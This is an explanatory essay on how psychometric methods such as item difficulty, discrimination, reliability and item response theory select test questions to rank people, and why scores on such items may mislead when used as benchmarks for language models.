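# Using Test Items Built to Separate People as Benchmarks for Language Models

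## How are test questions for people chosen, and how are language models scored?

Psychological and educational tests use questions or tasks to estimate qualities that cannot be observed directly, such as reading ability, mathematical skill or anxiety. Psychometrics is the field of building and checking these tests. Many of its methods help schools, universities and employers tell people apart. To do this, test makers look for questions that some people answer correctly and others do not.

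A language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. Developers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks take their questions from school exams, textbooks or websites, and others contain new questions written in the same style. A question that was once used to rank fourteen-year-olds may therefore be used to rank language models. People who work with tests and people who work with benchmarks both talk about scores, difficulty and ability, but they choose questions differently and draw different conclusions from the results.

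### From a draft to a finished test

Psychometricians call a single question or task an item. Partchev (2004), in *A visual guide to item response theory*, gives a simple example that asks for the area of a circle with a radius of 3 cm and offers three answers: 9.00, 18.85 and 28.27 square centimetres. The last is correct. The second is the circumference, so a pupil who picks it knows some geometry but has mixed up two formulas. The first is only the radius squared.

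Before writing an item like this, the test makers decide what the scores are for, which quality they want to measure and in whom, and how many items each part of the subject should get. Graziotin, Lenberg and colleagues (2020) describe the next steps in *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering*. Writers draft more items than the test needs, and experts in the subject argue for or against each one. The test makers then try the remaining items on a pilot sample, which should resemble the people the test is meant for; thirty participants is a reasonable minimum. Some test makers also ask a few participants to think aloud while they answer, which reveals wording that people misunderstand. The makers then compute statistics on the pilot answers, a step called item analysis, and drop the items that perform badly before running a larger field test.

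Large testing programmes work in much the same way. One example is TIMSS, the Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study, which compares school pupils across countries. Its *Developing Achievement Instruments* (2024) describes a cycle in which staff update the list of content to cover, write new items and scoring guides, run a full-scale field test and select items from it. According to Nguyen, Fang and Oberski (2024), in *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed benCHmarking of Large Language Models*, test makers repeat the item analysis on the answers from the real test and leave failing items out of the scoring.

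### Difficulty and discrimination

Item analysis mainly uses two numbers. The first is difficulty, which for an item marked right or wrong is the proportion p of test takers who answer it correctly. If 60 of 100 pupils in the pilot choose 28.27, the circle item has p = 0.60. A high p means an easy item, so some authors prefer the name "item facility". The value of p depends on the sample as well as the item, so the same item might have p = 0.20 among ten-year-olds and 0.99 among engineers.

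How far an item can spread people's scores depends only on p, the proportion of people who answer it correctly. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, the mean score is p. The mean of the squared scores is also p, since squaring changes neither 1 nor 0. The variance, the usual measure of spread, is the mean of the squared scores minus the square of the mean score, so it equals p − p², or p(1 − p). It is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. It falls to 0.0475 at p = 0.95 and to zero when everyone answers correctly.

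An item separates two people when one passes it and the other fails. Among 100 test takers, an item that 50 pass separates 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs. An item that 95 pass separates 95 × 5 = 475 pairs, and an item that all 100 pass separates none. Graziotin and colleagues treat a variance near zero as a reason to review an item rather than delete it automatically, but items that nearly everyone passes add little to a test meant to spread scores.

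Test makers also want the people who pass an item to be the people who do well on the rest of the test. Variance alone can't show this, because a coin toss also has a variance of 0.25, so test makers compute the item's discrimination, which is the correlation between success on the item and the score on the rest of the test. TIMSS (2025) publishes both numbers for every item, though its correlation uses the total score, which includes the item itself. A discrimination near zero means that success on the item is almost unrelated to the score on the rest of the test. A negative value means that weaker test takers did better on the item than stronger ones, and a wrong answer key is a common cause. Graziotin and colleagues advise test makers to consider removing items with a discrimination of zero or below.

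For a right-or-wrong item the correlation has a simple form:

discrimination = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p(1 − p))

Here M₁ is the average score, on the rest of the test, of those who passed the item, M₀ is the average of those who failed it, and s is the standard deviation of all those scores. Suppose the two averages are 8 points apart and s is also 8. At p = 0.5 the discrimination is 0.50. At p = 0.95, with the same gap, it is 0.22. The formula includes the item's variance, so an easy item gets a low value even when the few who fail it are much weaker than the rest. EdTech Books' *Item Statistics and Analysis* gives the rule of thumb that very easy and very hard items have little or no discriminating power. Hambleton (2025), in *Comparison of CTT and IRT*, mentions that psychometricians often prefer a related coefficient, the biserial correlation, because it changes less from one group of test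 takers to another.

### Reliability and validity

A person who took the same test twice would rarely get the same score. Classical test theory, the older body of psychometric methods, treats an observed score as the sum of a true score and a random error. The true score is the average the person would get over endless repetitions of the test. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores rather than error.

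If test scores across a whole city have a variance of 100, of which 20 is error, reliability is 80/100, or 0.80. In a selective school where pupils resemble one another, true scores might have a variance of only 20 while the error stays at 20. The same test would then have a reliability of 20/40, or 0.50. A reliability figure therefore describes a test in a particular population. Choosing items that separate people raises reliability, because those items add to the variance of true scores. An item that everyone passes adds one point to every score, so it doesn't change the differences between them.

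A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. The University of Minnesota's *Item Analysis Report* compares such a test to a scale whose readings are consistent but always 10% off. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the quality it is said to measure. The National Academies' *Tests as Measurements*, a chapter on school tests that decide a pupil's future, describes two main threats to it. A test may leave out important parts of the quality, as a mathematics test without geometry would, or its score may depend on something else, such as the reading skill needed for a long word problem. The chapter adds that test users must validate each inference they make from a score, and that every new purpose needs its own evidence, even for an old and respected test.

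High discrimination does not prove that an item is valid. According to teaching notes from the University of Delaware, discrimination compares an item with the total score, and there is almost never proof that the total score is valid. A hundred items that all depend on reading speed would correlate strongly with one another, even if the test was meant to measure something else. An item with low discrimination is not necessarily bad either, since it may test a kind of learning that few other items on the test measure.

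### The two-parameter model

The classical item statistics, p and discrimination, change with the people who take the test, and a person's total score changes with the items on it. Psychometricians developed item response theory (IRT) in an effort to describe people independently of the particular items and, if possible, items independently of the particular people. IRT is a family of models that give the probability of a correct answer from the test taker's ability and the item's properties.

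Baker (2001), in *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, starts with the latent trait, the unobserved quantity behind the answers. Its usual symbol is θ (theta), and psychometricians place it on a scale with zero in the middle, where most people fall between −3 and +3. In the two-parameter model the probability P of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The parameter b is the item's difficulty, now expressed as a point on the ability scale. A test taker whose θ equals b has an even chance of answering correctly. The parameter a is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply that chance rises around b. When a is large, most people slightly below b fail the item and most people slightly above it succeed. Baker notes that the two parameters describe only the shape of the curve, not whether the item measures the intended trait.

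Using the model requires estimates of a and b. In a calibration study, many people answer the items, and a program looks for the values of a and b that best fit their answers. Two test takers can then answer different questions and still get comparable estimates of θ, but only if the model is right for those people and items. Researchers have since fitted the same model to language models' answers.

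IRT also gives a measure of how much an item contributes to the estimate of a test taker's ability. Item information is

I = a² P(1 − P)

An item's information is P(1 − P). This is the same formula as the earlier p(1 − p), except that P is the chance of success for a test taker at one level of ability instead of an average over a sample. Information is largest where the test taker's ability θ equals the item's difficulty b, and it falls on both sides. The information from each item adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total.

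An item with a = 1.5 and b = 0 is suited to people in the middle of the scale. For a test taker at θ = 0, P is 0.5 and the information is 2.25 × 0.25 = 0.5625. For a very able test taker at θ = 4, P is 0.9975 and the information is about 0.0055, which is about a hundred times less. The last column of the table shows the effect on a test of forty such items.

| Ability θ | Chance of success P | Item information | Expected score out of 40 |
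|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.5625 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 0.818 | 0.3356 | 32.7 |
| 2 | 0.953 | 0.1016 | 38.1 |
| 3 | 0.989 | 0.0244 | 39.6 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.0055 | 39.9 |

Moving from θ = 0 to θ = 1 raises the expected score by almost 13 points, while moving from 3 to 4, an equal distance on the ability scale, raises it by about a third of a point. A test taker at θ = 4 would get all forty items right about nine times in ten, and the standard estimation method assigns a perfect score an ability of plus infinity. The test therefore shows little more than that this person is somewhere above the range it covers.

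None of this is a defect if the test takers are ordinary pupils. A test maker chooses the ability levels at which a test should be most informative. For a scholarship test, Baker would put the peak at the cutoff score and accept poor precision elsewhere. Multiple-choice items provide even less information because weak test takers sometimes guess right. In Baker's example, an item with a = 1.5 and b = 1 yields 0.34 units of information about a test taker at θ = 0 without guessing, but 0.142 when even the weakest have a one-in-five chance of success.

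### Two readings of a score

Suppose a pupil gets 34 of 40 items right. That score means little on its own, and there are two common ways to interpret it. A norm-referenced interpretation compares her with a reference group of other test takers, called the norm group. For example, she might have scored higher than 90% of them. A criterion-referenced interpretation compares her with a fixed standard. She answered 85% of the items correctly and has probably mastered about 85% of the skills the test covers. This second interpretation doesn't depend on how other pupils scored.

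The measurement specialist Popham argues in *Popham on the Types of Test* that the terms "norm-referenced" and "criterion-referenced" describe interpretations of test results, not two kinds of test, as teachers often assume. A school district can build a test to find out what its pupils have mastered, which is a criterion-referenced interpretation. After collecting results for several years, it can also use the test to rank each new pupil against earlier ones, which is a norm-referenced interpretation. Popham recommends the criterion-referenced interpretation for most classroom decisions, since a teacher needs to know what pupils can and cannot do. The exception is when the number of places is fixed. If an advanced class has room for five pupils, the school has to compare pupils to find the best five.

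Scores on the same test can be read as a ranking or as a measure of mastery, but the intended reading affects which items a test maker keeps. For ranking, the statistics described above are the right guide. For mastery, an easy item on essential knowledge may be worth keeping even if it discriminates poorly. Graziotin and colleagues suggest checking such an item by comparing p before and after teaching. If 20% of a class pass an item in September and 95% pass it in June, the item reflects the teaching well, even though it barely separates pupils in June.

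A criterion-referenced reading of a score requires a clear description of the skills being tested, because "85% mastered" is meaningless without one.

### How a benchmark produces a score

To benchmark a language model, an evaluator selects items, scores the model on each one and combines the scores (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025, *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*). In the standard case, the evaluator uses every item, gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and takes the mean, which is the model's accuracy. A model that answers 1,200 of 1,500 items correctly has an accuracy of 80%.

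A leaderboard is a table that ranks models by such a score, often averaged over several benchmarks. The version of the Open LLM Leaderboard that Hofmann and colleagues used covered six benchmarks, including MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects; GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; and HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

Accuracy gives every item the same weight. Nguyen and colleagues give an example with one easy item and two hard ones. A model that solves the easy item and one hard item gets the same accuracy as a model that solves both hard items, although the second result suggests greater ability. A plain count of correct answers on a school test has the same weakness. The larger difference between benchmarks and tests for people is in how the items are chosen.

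Their example is GSM8K, whose makers wanted a large, high-quality set of moderately difficult grade-school math problems for language models. Crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, wrote the problems. The makers settled disagreements over answers, brought the error rate below 2%, and used the model GPT-3 to check that the problems were hard enough. The finished set has 8,500 problems with solutions. No representative sample of pupils took them, and the makers did not choose items by their discrimination. Nguyen and colleagues also object that the set follows no stated curriculum or grade level and covers algebra but not geometry or data. These gaps are partly explained by the fact that a benchmark of this kind usually supplies material for training models as well as testing them, so its makers need thousands of items, and trying each one properly on schoolchildren would be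 expensive.

Comparisons between models and people are often imprecise for a similar reason. A benchmark's human score tends to come from whoever was available. MMLU used crowd workers, and MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, used six university students. Neither group is a norm group in the psychometric sense, because neither represents a wider population.

People also read language model scores as norm-referenced or criterion-referenced, usually without using those terms. A leaderboard rank is norm-referenced, with other models as the norm group. An accuracy of 95% on school mathematics invites the criterion-referenced reading that the model has mastered nearly all of school mathematics. That reading is justified only if the items cover the subject. If the makers of a human exam followed the usual procedure, they kept each item because it separated pupils who already had a great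 deal in common. Benchmark users take items chosen for that purpose as evidence of what a machine can do.

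## What is left out when questions are chosen to separate people?

Test publishers have to compare each pupil with the rest of the country using few questions. In *Why Standardized Tests Don't Measure Educational Quality* (1999), an article for the educators' association ASCD, Popham writes that the achievement tests American schools used at the time often covered a whole subject with 40 to 50 items. Publishers therefore want every item to spread the scores, and items that 40 to 60% of pupils pass do this well. Publishers usually leave out items that 80% or more pass, and will probably remove any that remain when they revise the test.

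The limits lie roughly there because an item separates fewer pairs of pupils as its pass rate moves further from half. Among 100 pupils, an item separates 2,400 pairs if 40 or 60 pass it, 1,600 if 80 pass and 900 if 90 pass.

Popham objects that publishers lose items on important material this way. Pupils tend to do well on what teachers stress, and teachers stress what they think is important. Suppose 55% of pupils can read a bar chart, and better teaching raises that to 85%. The bar chart item now separates pupils poorly, although reading bar charts matters as much as before. The better teachers teach something important, the less likely it is to stay on the test. For this reason, among others, Popham compares judging schools by these scores to "measuring temperature with a tablespoon". He does not object to using the scores to compare pupils.

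Publishers also have a reason to keep items that depend little on teaching, because pupils differ in what they bring to school. In one of Popham's examples, lightly altered from a real science test for eleven- and twelve-year-olds, pupils read that a plant's fruit always contains seeds and then choose which of orange, pumpkin, apple and celery is not a fruit. A child who has eaten celery at home has an advantage over one who hasn't. Popham is describing general practice, so each test needs to be checked for how much important content it has lost and how much of this other material it has gained.

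### When nearly everyone succeeds

Popham recounts in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014) that during the Second World War the psychologist Robert Glaser tested trainees for bomber crews and interpreted each score by comparing it with those of earlier trainees. In the late 1950s Glaser took up programmed instruction, in which students work through material in small steps and must complete each step before the next. Course writers revised their lessons until they worked, and often nearly every student learned the material. Scores then bunched at the top, and comparing one near-perfect score with another was pointless. In 1963 Glaser proposed the criterion-referenced interpretation for cases like this.

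In 1969, Popham and his colleague Husek pointed out that much of traditional psychometric theory did not work well for criterion-referenced tests, according to the summary in Livingston's (1980) *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*. Reliability is an example. Suppose thirty trainees have all mastered a forty-step safety check, and each scores 39 or 40 because of an occasional slip. Their true scores hardly vary, so nearly all the variance in the observed scores is error and the reliability is close to zero. Yet the test classifies all thirty correctly. Item discrimination doesn't help either, because the correlation used to measure it is undefined for an item that everyone passes.

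Livingston found that, ten years later, specialists still gave different answers to basic questions such as how to measure the reliability of a criterion-referenced test. He traced some of the confusion to Glaser's original article, which had combined the idea of an absolute standard of quality with that of a detailed description of the behaviour a test should cover.

Woodson, in *The Issue of Item and Test Variance for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, called it an error to conclude, as some specialists had, that the items in a criterion-referenced test need no variance at all. An item may show no variance in one sample, Woodson argued, but it must vary in the population the test is meant for. For example, an item on fractions may look useless if only pupils who have finished the course take it, but it varies a great deal when pupils who haven't started the course take it too.

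A defender of Popham and Husek could accept Woodson's rule for material that schools teach, as long as the population includes people who haven't learned it yet. The rule's implications are less clear for knowledge that everyone in the population has. Ten-year-olds all know that they can't see with their eyes closed, both before and after a science course. By Woodson's rule, an item about this has no place in their test, and their school loses nothing by leaving it out. But the rule applies to a particular population. If the test takers include language models and some of those models fail the item, then responses to it do vary, and it may be worth asking.

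### Differences between people and effects of experiments

Psychologists who study differences between people have the same difficulty as test publishers, because a quality that doesn't vary gives them nothing to correlate. In *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, Cronbach (1957) called them correlational psychologists and described how far apart they and experimental psychologists had grown. Experimental psychologists change the conditions and observe the consequences, usually by comparing averages, so they count differences between people who receive the same treatment as error. Correlational psychologists study the existing differences between people, and they try to treat everyone alike because differences in treatment are error to them.

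Cronbach also saw that success in one camp can leave the other with less to do. If an engineer simplifies a job until anyone can do it, an aptitude test for that job no longer predicts who will do it well. Glaser's courses had much the same effect on tests that ranked students.

Cronbach wanted psychologists to combine the two methods, and one of his examples shows what each can miss. Wolfgang Böhm, in Vienna, showed some children a sound film about a small boy and his toy elephant at the zoo, and gave matched groups the words of the soundtrack to read. Average comprehension was almost the same for both. But scores on a general mental test correlated 0.77 on average with learning from the film, and only 0.30 with learning from the text. Comparing only the averages would have missed this difference, and so would a correlational study of the text alone.

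A capacity that everyone has to much the same degree is a poor subject for a study of individual differences, even if it is a good one for an experiment. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) measured how large this problem is by testing how consistently seven well-known laboratory tasks rank people. In one of them, the Stroop task, people name the colour in which a word appears. They take longer when the word "red" appears in blue than when it appears in red, and the extra time is the Stroop effect. This effect is one of the most dependable findings in psychology, and it appeared every time when many laboratories repeated a set of experiments in a joint project.

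Hedge and colleagues ran three studies with 50, 62 and 42 undergraduates. Each student did the tasks in two 90-minute sessions about three weeks apart, with several hundred trials per task. They then calculated retest reliability, which is the share of the total variance (between people, between sessions and error) that is between people. A value of 1 would mean every student got the same score both times, and a value near 0 means the task barely distinguishes students. The table gives the main results, with two figures where two studies used the same task.

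| Task | What the score measures | Retest reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop | Extra time to name a colour when the word names a different one | 0.60, 0.66 |
| Flanker | Extra time to report an arrow's direction when the arrows around it point the other way | 0.40, 0.57 |
| Go/no-go | Key presses in response to a letter that the student should ignore | 0.76, 0.76 |
| Stop-signal | Time needed to cancel a response after a tone | 0.36, 0.49 |
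| Posner cueing | Extra time to notice a target when an arrow has pointed to the wrong side | 0.70 |
| Number and hand | Extra time when the left hand responds to large numbers and the right hand to small ones | 0.22 |
| Navon, conflict | Extra errors in reporting small letters that form a different large letter | 0.82 |
| Navon, precedence | Extra time to report the small letters rather than the large one | 0.00 |

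The last row is the clearest case. People respond faster to the large letter than to the small ones, and Hedge and colleagues found this effect to be highly robust and similar in size in both sessions, yet it was no use for ranking students. For comparison, the same students filled in an impulsive-behaviour questionnaire designed to measure individual differences, and its five scales had reliabilities between 0.70 and 0.91.

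Imprecise measurement is only part of the explanation. In the first study, students' response times when all the arrows in the flanker task pointed the same way had a reliability of 0.74 and a typical error of 24 milliseconds. The extra time caused by conflicting arrows had a smaller typical error, 15 milliseconds, but its reliability was only 0.40. If the sessions did not differ overall, these figures imply that students varied by about 40 milliseconds in ordinary speed but only about 12 milliseconds in the extra time. Experimenters subtract the two times because this removes most of what makes a student generally fast or slow, but the differences that remain are small compared with the error.

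Variance between people raises reliability, but it also makes an average effect harder to establish, because the statistical test divides the average by a measure of that spread. Experimenters who have spent decades looking for effects that always replicate have tended to settle on tasks on which people differ little.

This is only a tendency. Hedge and colleagues note that an effect can in principle be large on average and also vary reliably between people, and the go/no-go task comes fairly close to a good ranking measure. However, the 0.82 is partly due to one student who made a great many errors in both sessions, and without that student it is 0.74. A task with low reliability may still measure the process it was designed to reveal.

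Low reliability also weakens the correlations that psychologists use to build a picture of the mind. The correlation they can expect to observe between two tasks is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the tasks' reliabilities. If two tasks have reliabilities of 0.40 and 0.60, a true correlation of 0.50 will show up as about 0.24. A mental process that everyone shares can therefore be hard to detect in a table of correlations.

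The same difficulty arises when researchers compare models with people. *CogBattery* (2026), a comparison of people and language models on laboratory tasks, cites the reliability paradox as a reason for care when comparing how scores on different tasks correlate. It limits that comparison to four groups of people who had each done several of the tasks. Psychologists often check tests with factor analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying qualities behind many correlated answers. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that this method needs meaningful variation between people.

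### Why a school can skip the basics

Schools can accept these omissions because they know a good deal about their pupils before the test. A fourteen-year-old who can solve a quadratic equation can almost certainly count, follow a simple instruction and understand that a bag holds fewer apples after someone takes one out. Examiners don't check these basics because they assume that anyone who passes the harder items has them, and with people this assumption is nearly always right.

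When a pupil passes a harder item, an examiner can infer that the pupil has a basic skill partly because almost everyone in the population has it. Suppose 99% of fourteen-year-olds have the basic skill, and half of all fourteen-year-olds pass the harder item. Even if every pupil without the skill passed, they would make up only 1 in 50 of those who pass. The examiner can reach this conclusion without knowing what the harder item tests.

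Children learn to count before they learn to add, and to add before they learn algebra, and each skill uses the earlier ones. A pupil's success in algebra is therefore evidence that the pupil can add, even at a school where many cannot.

An evaluator can't rely on either kind of support when testing a language model. The figure of 99% is for fourteen-year-olds, so it doesn't apply to a model. Developers also train models on text that follows no school curriculum, so a model need not acquire skills in the order that children do. A model that passes the harder items may well have the basics too, and for many skills it surely does, but showing this takes separate evidence, which a test built for people wasn't designed to provide.

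### An example with 100 items

Suppose a test maker writes 100 items on a subject and tries them on a large sample of people. Everyone passes 60, about half pass another 30, and almost nobody passes the last 10. The test maker wants to rank people, so he keeps only the 30 that about half passed. An evaluator later gives all 100 items to two language models.

| Items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
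| 60 that all people pass | 40 | 60 |
| 30 middling items, which make up the test | 28 | 24 |
| 10 very hard items | 2 | 2 |
| Score on the test | 93% | 80% |
| Score on all 100 items | 70% | 86% |

Model A leads by 13 percentage points on the test, but model B leads by 16 on the full set. Anyone who saw only the test results would pick the wrong model for work that depends on the whole subject.

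This reversal could not happen among people. A person who gets 28 middling items and 2 hard ones right would score 90 on the full set, and a person who gets 24 and 2 right would score 86, because both would also get all 60 easy items right. Dropping the easy items saves an hour of testing without changing the order of the two people, so the test maker made no mistake in dropping them.

The order would change even if model A failed fewer of the easy items. Model A answers four more middling items than model B, so it loses its lead on the full set once it fails five of the 60 easy items. A model that can do 55 of the 60 things everyone can do would probably seem competent in casual use.

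The numbers are invented and show only that a reversal is possible. If the model with more correct answers on the test also passes at least as many easy items and does no worse on the hard ones, the shorter test gives the right order. If all the models pass all 60 easy items, those items are as useless for ranking models as they are for ranking people. The argument matters in practice only if some models fail questions that people find easy. There are signs that some do. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that eight models failed the same three of its 100 questions in every run. Its makers meant all 100 to be trivially easy for people, but nobody had tried them on a human sample.

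The total of 100 isn't a neutral standard either. If the test maker had written 20 easy items instead of 60, the basics would count for less, and a user who needs help only with the hardest problems might reasonably ignore the easy items altogether. Still, the example shows that we can't tell from a model's score on the middling items how it would do on the easy ones. Benchmark makers make the same kind of cut when they drop the items that every current model passes, except that their reference group is models instead of people.

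### The same argument about machines

*The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Davis, 2014) applied this reasoning to AI programs before today's language models existed. Several researchers had proposed school science exams as a goal for the field. Davis replied that exam writers concentrate on what students find hard. Mastering the hard parts is fairly good evidence that a student has mastered the subject, but not that a program has, because in many cases "what is difficult for humans is easy for AI systems, and vice versa".

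The exams leave out what "any [human] fool knows", as Davis put it. For example, a watermelon doesn't fit into a sandwich bag, and folding it won't help, but a piece of it would fit. Opening a window cools a warm room when it is cold outside. Davis thought advanced work requires such knowledge too. A chemist following the description of an experiment has to know that liquid poured from a test tube ends up in the beaker below, and that a tube held upside down over the table will spill. A chemistry textbook doesn't explain this, and a chemistry exam is unlikely to test it.

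Davis looked for knowledge of this kind in a practice version of the physics test that American students take for college admission. Eight of its 75 questions drew on knowledge of the everyday world, most of them very slightly. By far the best example asked what an airplane might be doing if a ring on a chain hangs straight down towards the cabin floor. Davis acknowledged that a test for people may have good reasons to include few such questions, since a question about airplanes could favour students who have flown. In a New York State science test for nine- and ten-year-olds, practically every question involved the everyday world, but Davis still found the coverage of basic physics inadequate for judging a program.

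Davis judged that a program could pass these exams with very little everyday knowledge, and so rejected the argument that a good score proves it has some. Davis formed this opinion by reading the questions and had no such program to test. Five years later, *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019) described Aristo, a program whose grades on New York's science exams had risen from an F to an A. The result showed that machines could do well on these exams, but it could not show how they would do on questions that the exams don't contain.

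According to Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, people who give an intelligence test to a person assume that the person has human intelligence, and want to know how much. With a machine, Roitblat writes, "we need to ask whether the machine has intelligence". The distinction matters because many test questions are only indirect signs of the quality being tested. A large vocabulary goes with high intelligence in people because of how people live and learn, so a vocabulary test can help to rank them. A model's designers determine its vocabulary, so the size of that vocabulary is not a sign of anything else. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) makes the same objection with a more extreme case, which testers of people can safely ignore. A computer might consist of nothing but separate programs for the usual kinds of intelligence test question,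 such as number sequences and verbal analogies.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) give the most exact version of the argument in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They begin by asking why a short exam can show that a person understands a concept when it samples only a few of the endless ways to use that concept. They answer that people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and that these follow patterns. Someone who thinks that the three lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get haikus wrong in the same way every time, so one well-chosen question exposes the mistake.

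In their notation, an interpretation f of a concept is a rule that labels every possible example as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of all interpretations that people might hold. A keystone set S is a smallest set of examples with this property:

if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Any person who gets all the examples in S right must therefore have the correct interpretation. But the guarantee covers only interpretations in F_h. Let F_l be the set of interpretations that a language model might have. If F_l contains a mistaken interpretation that no person would hold, a model with that interpretation may get every example in S right and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding. They show that a keystone test is valid for models if F_l and F_h are the same. The test also works under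 a weaker condition, that every mistaken interpretation a model might have is one that people might have too.

A model that answers 95% of a random sample of exam questions correctly should answer about 95% of another sample from the same exam correctly. But its score may not predict how well it does on other kinds of tasks, which are usually the ones users care about.

To look for potemkin understanding in practice, researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers then asked it to use the concept in three ways. The models failed 40% of the time at producing an example and 40% of the time at editing one. When judging whether an example was genuine, they were wrong roughly 27% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o, one of the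 seven, could explain a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, but then failed to write lines that rhymed.

All seven models are old by now, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks, because Mancoridis and colleagues treat a correct definition as a keystone, which builds in the assumption that a person who can define a concept can also use it. Many students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium, the central concept of game theory, but can't find one in a simple game. Teachers know this, so they set problems as well as asking for definitions.

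## Why were tests for people given to machines, and what is the case for doing so?

In 1973 the AI researcher Allen Newell complained that psychologists were each studying a small part of the mind and nobody was putting the results together. One remedy he suggested was a single program that could take a whole intelligence test, such as the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS). *Psychometric artificial intelligence* (2011) recalls this suggestion and stresses how varied the WAIS is. People who take it copy patterns with blocks, put pictures in an order that tells a story, and answer general questions, such as why car tyres are rubber and not plastic. Newell's program would have to take in the instructions for each task as well as carry it out.

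Programs that could solve a single kind of test question already existed. *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, surveyed about thirty of them, the earliest from the 1960s. One of the first completed series of letters, and another solved puzzles of the form "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which figure?" Their makers mainly wanted to learn how people solve such problems, and interest then faded for about twenty years.

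### Intelligence tests as the goal of AI

In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003) built on Newell's suggestion and proposed defining AI as the attempt to build machines that do at least solidly on every established and validated test of mental ability. They called this psychometric AI and included tests of creativity and mechanical ability as well as IQ tests. A test has a clear start and end and a definite result, so it can settle arguments that would otherwise never end. Tests also divide the problem into manageable pieces, whereas the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, was far out of reach in 2003.

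Bringsjord and Schimanski also argued that a machine that could pass validated tests would probably be capable of much else. Success on one test doesn't support that conclusion, as their own robot, PERI, shows. PERI could look at a block puzzle, work out a solution within seconds and build it with a mechanical gripper. But it used a procedure written for block puzzles, so its success, unlike a person's, implied nothing about its vocabulary or its grasp of stories. To address this, they required success on all the tests, including ones that PERI had never seen.

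After IBM's computer Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the psychologist Detterman (2011), in *A challenge to Watson*, offered to put together a unique set of tests that would give a computer an actual IQ score. At the first level of the challenge, programmers could supply data and then add algorithms to organise it. At the second, they had to supply all the algorithms before the data, and the computer had to organise the information by itself, as people do.

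### A small program with an average IQ

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that a student project had already taken up much of this challenge in 2003. Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, describe the project's program, which had about 960 lines of code and a list of words. It used keywords to identify each question's type. To find the next number in a series, it tried a few standard rules. For 3, 5, 9, 17, 33, doubling and subtracting one gives 65. To find two letters that complete *ma*, *fa* and *chara*, it searched its word list until it found *de*.

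Sanghi and Dowe gave the program twelve IQ tests, and its average score was 96.27, compared with a supposed human average of about 100. It scored between 95 and 112.5 on eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, but 108, 84, 60 and 59 on four tests from websites. It did well on mathematics and patterns, and badly on general knowledge and language.

Sanghi and Dowe also helped the program. They retyped most of the questions in a format it could read. When it couldn't handle a question with n possible answers, they gave it 1/n of a point, the average score from guessing. It couldn't handle most of the common question types, including matrices, pictures and odd-one-out questions.

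The 2003 paper leaves open whether the program is intelligent. Some readers might say it is. Others might conclude that IQ tests are easy to automate because they are fixed lists of questions with known answers, whereas the questioner in a Turing test can react to what the machine has just written. By 2012, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argued more firmly that the program's success showed that ordinary IQ tests are not for machines.

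This is good evidence that a machine can get an average IQ score without average intelligence. It is weaker evidence against psychometric AI, because Newell and Bringsjord had asked for success on broad test batteries and the program could do only a few types of question. Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid ask whether people disagree about using human tests for machines partly because they have different tests in mind, as the people in this dispute clearly did.

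A defender of human tests can add that language models are much closer to what Newell wanted. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that very few of the thirty programs handled more than one kind of test, and that programmers tended to build much of the solution into them. They warned that a collection of such specialised programs could pass even a varied battery of tests. A language model takes instructions for many kinds of task in ordinary words, and nobody has to write a separate procedure for number series. The 2003 result therefore doesn't transfer directly to language models, although their training data may have included the test questions or very similar ones.

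### Difficulty without a population

Detterman could have responded to the 2003 program by choosing questions that it failed. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo expected this approach to lead to something like a CAPTCHA, the distorted-letter puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. Such a battery would distinguish people from the software of its time without measuring intelligence, and its makers would have to replace it as software improved.

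They also pointed out that IQ tests leave out abilities that almost all people share, and that machines have no natural norm group. A machine can behave in any way its programmers can devise, so there is no meaningful average machine. Someone could even write one that fails the easy items and passes the hard ones. An item's difficulty, as test makers usually calculate it, then depends entirely on which machines the tester includes.

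Their alternative was to calculate an item's difficulty from the item itself. In an earlier test by Hernández-Orallo, the C-test, the difficulty k of a letter series x is roughly

k(x) = the number of instructions in the shortest program that produces x

A series that repeats one letter needs very few instructions, and one that alternates between two rules needs more. The C-test used series with k from 7 to 14, because its makers thought series with a lower k were trivial and those with a higher k were too hard. People's scores on it correlated strongly with their scores on some IQ tests. But the 960-line program, which had a few built-in rules, scored slightly better than people on the C-test and solved some of its most complex series, even though the test defined difficulty by calculation.

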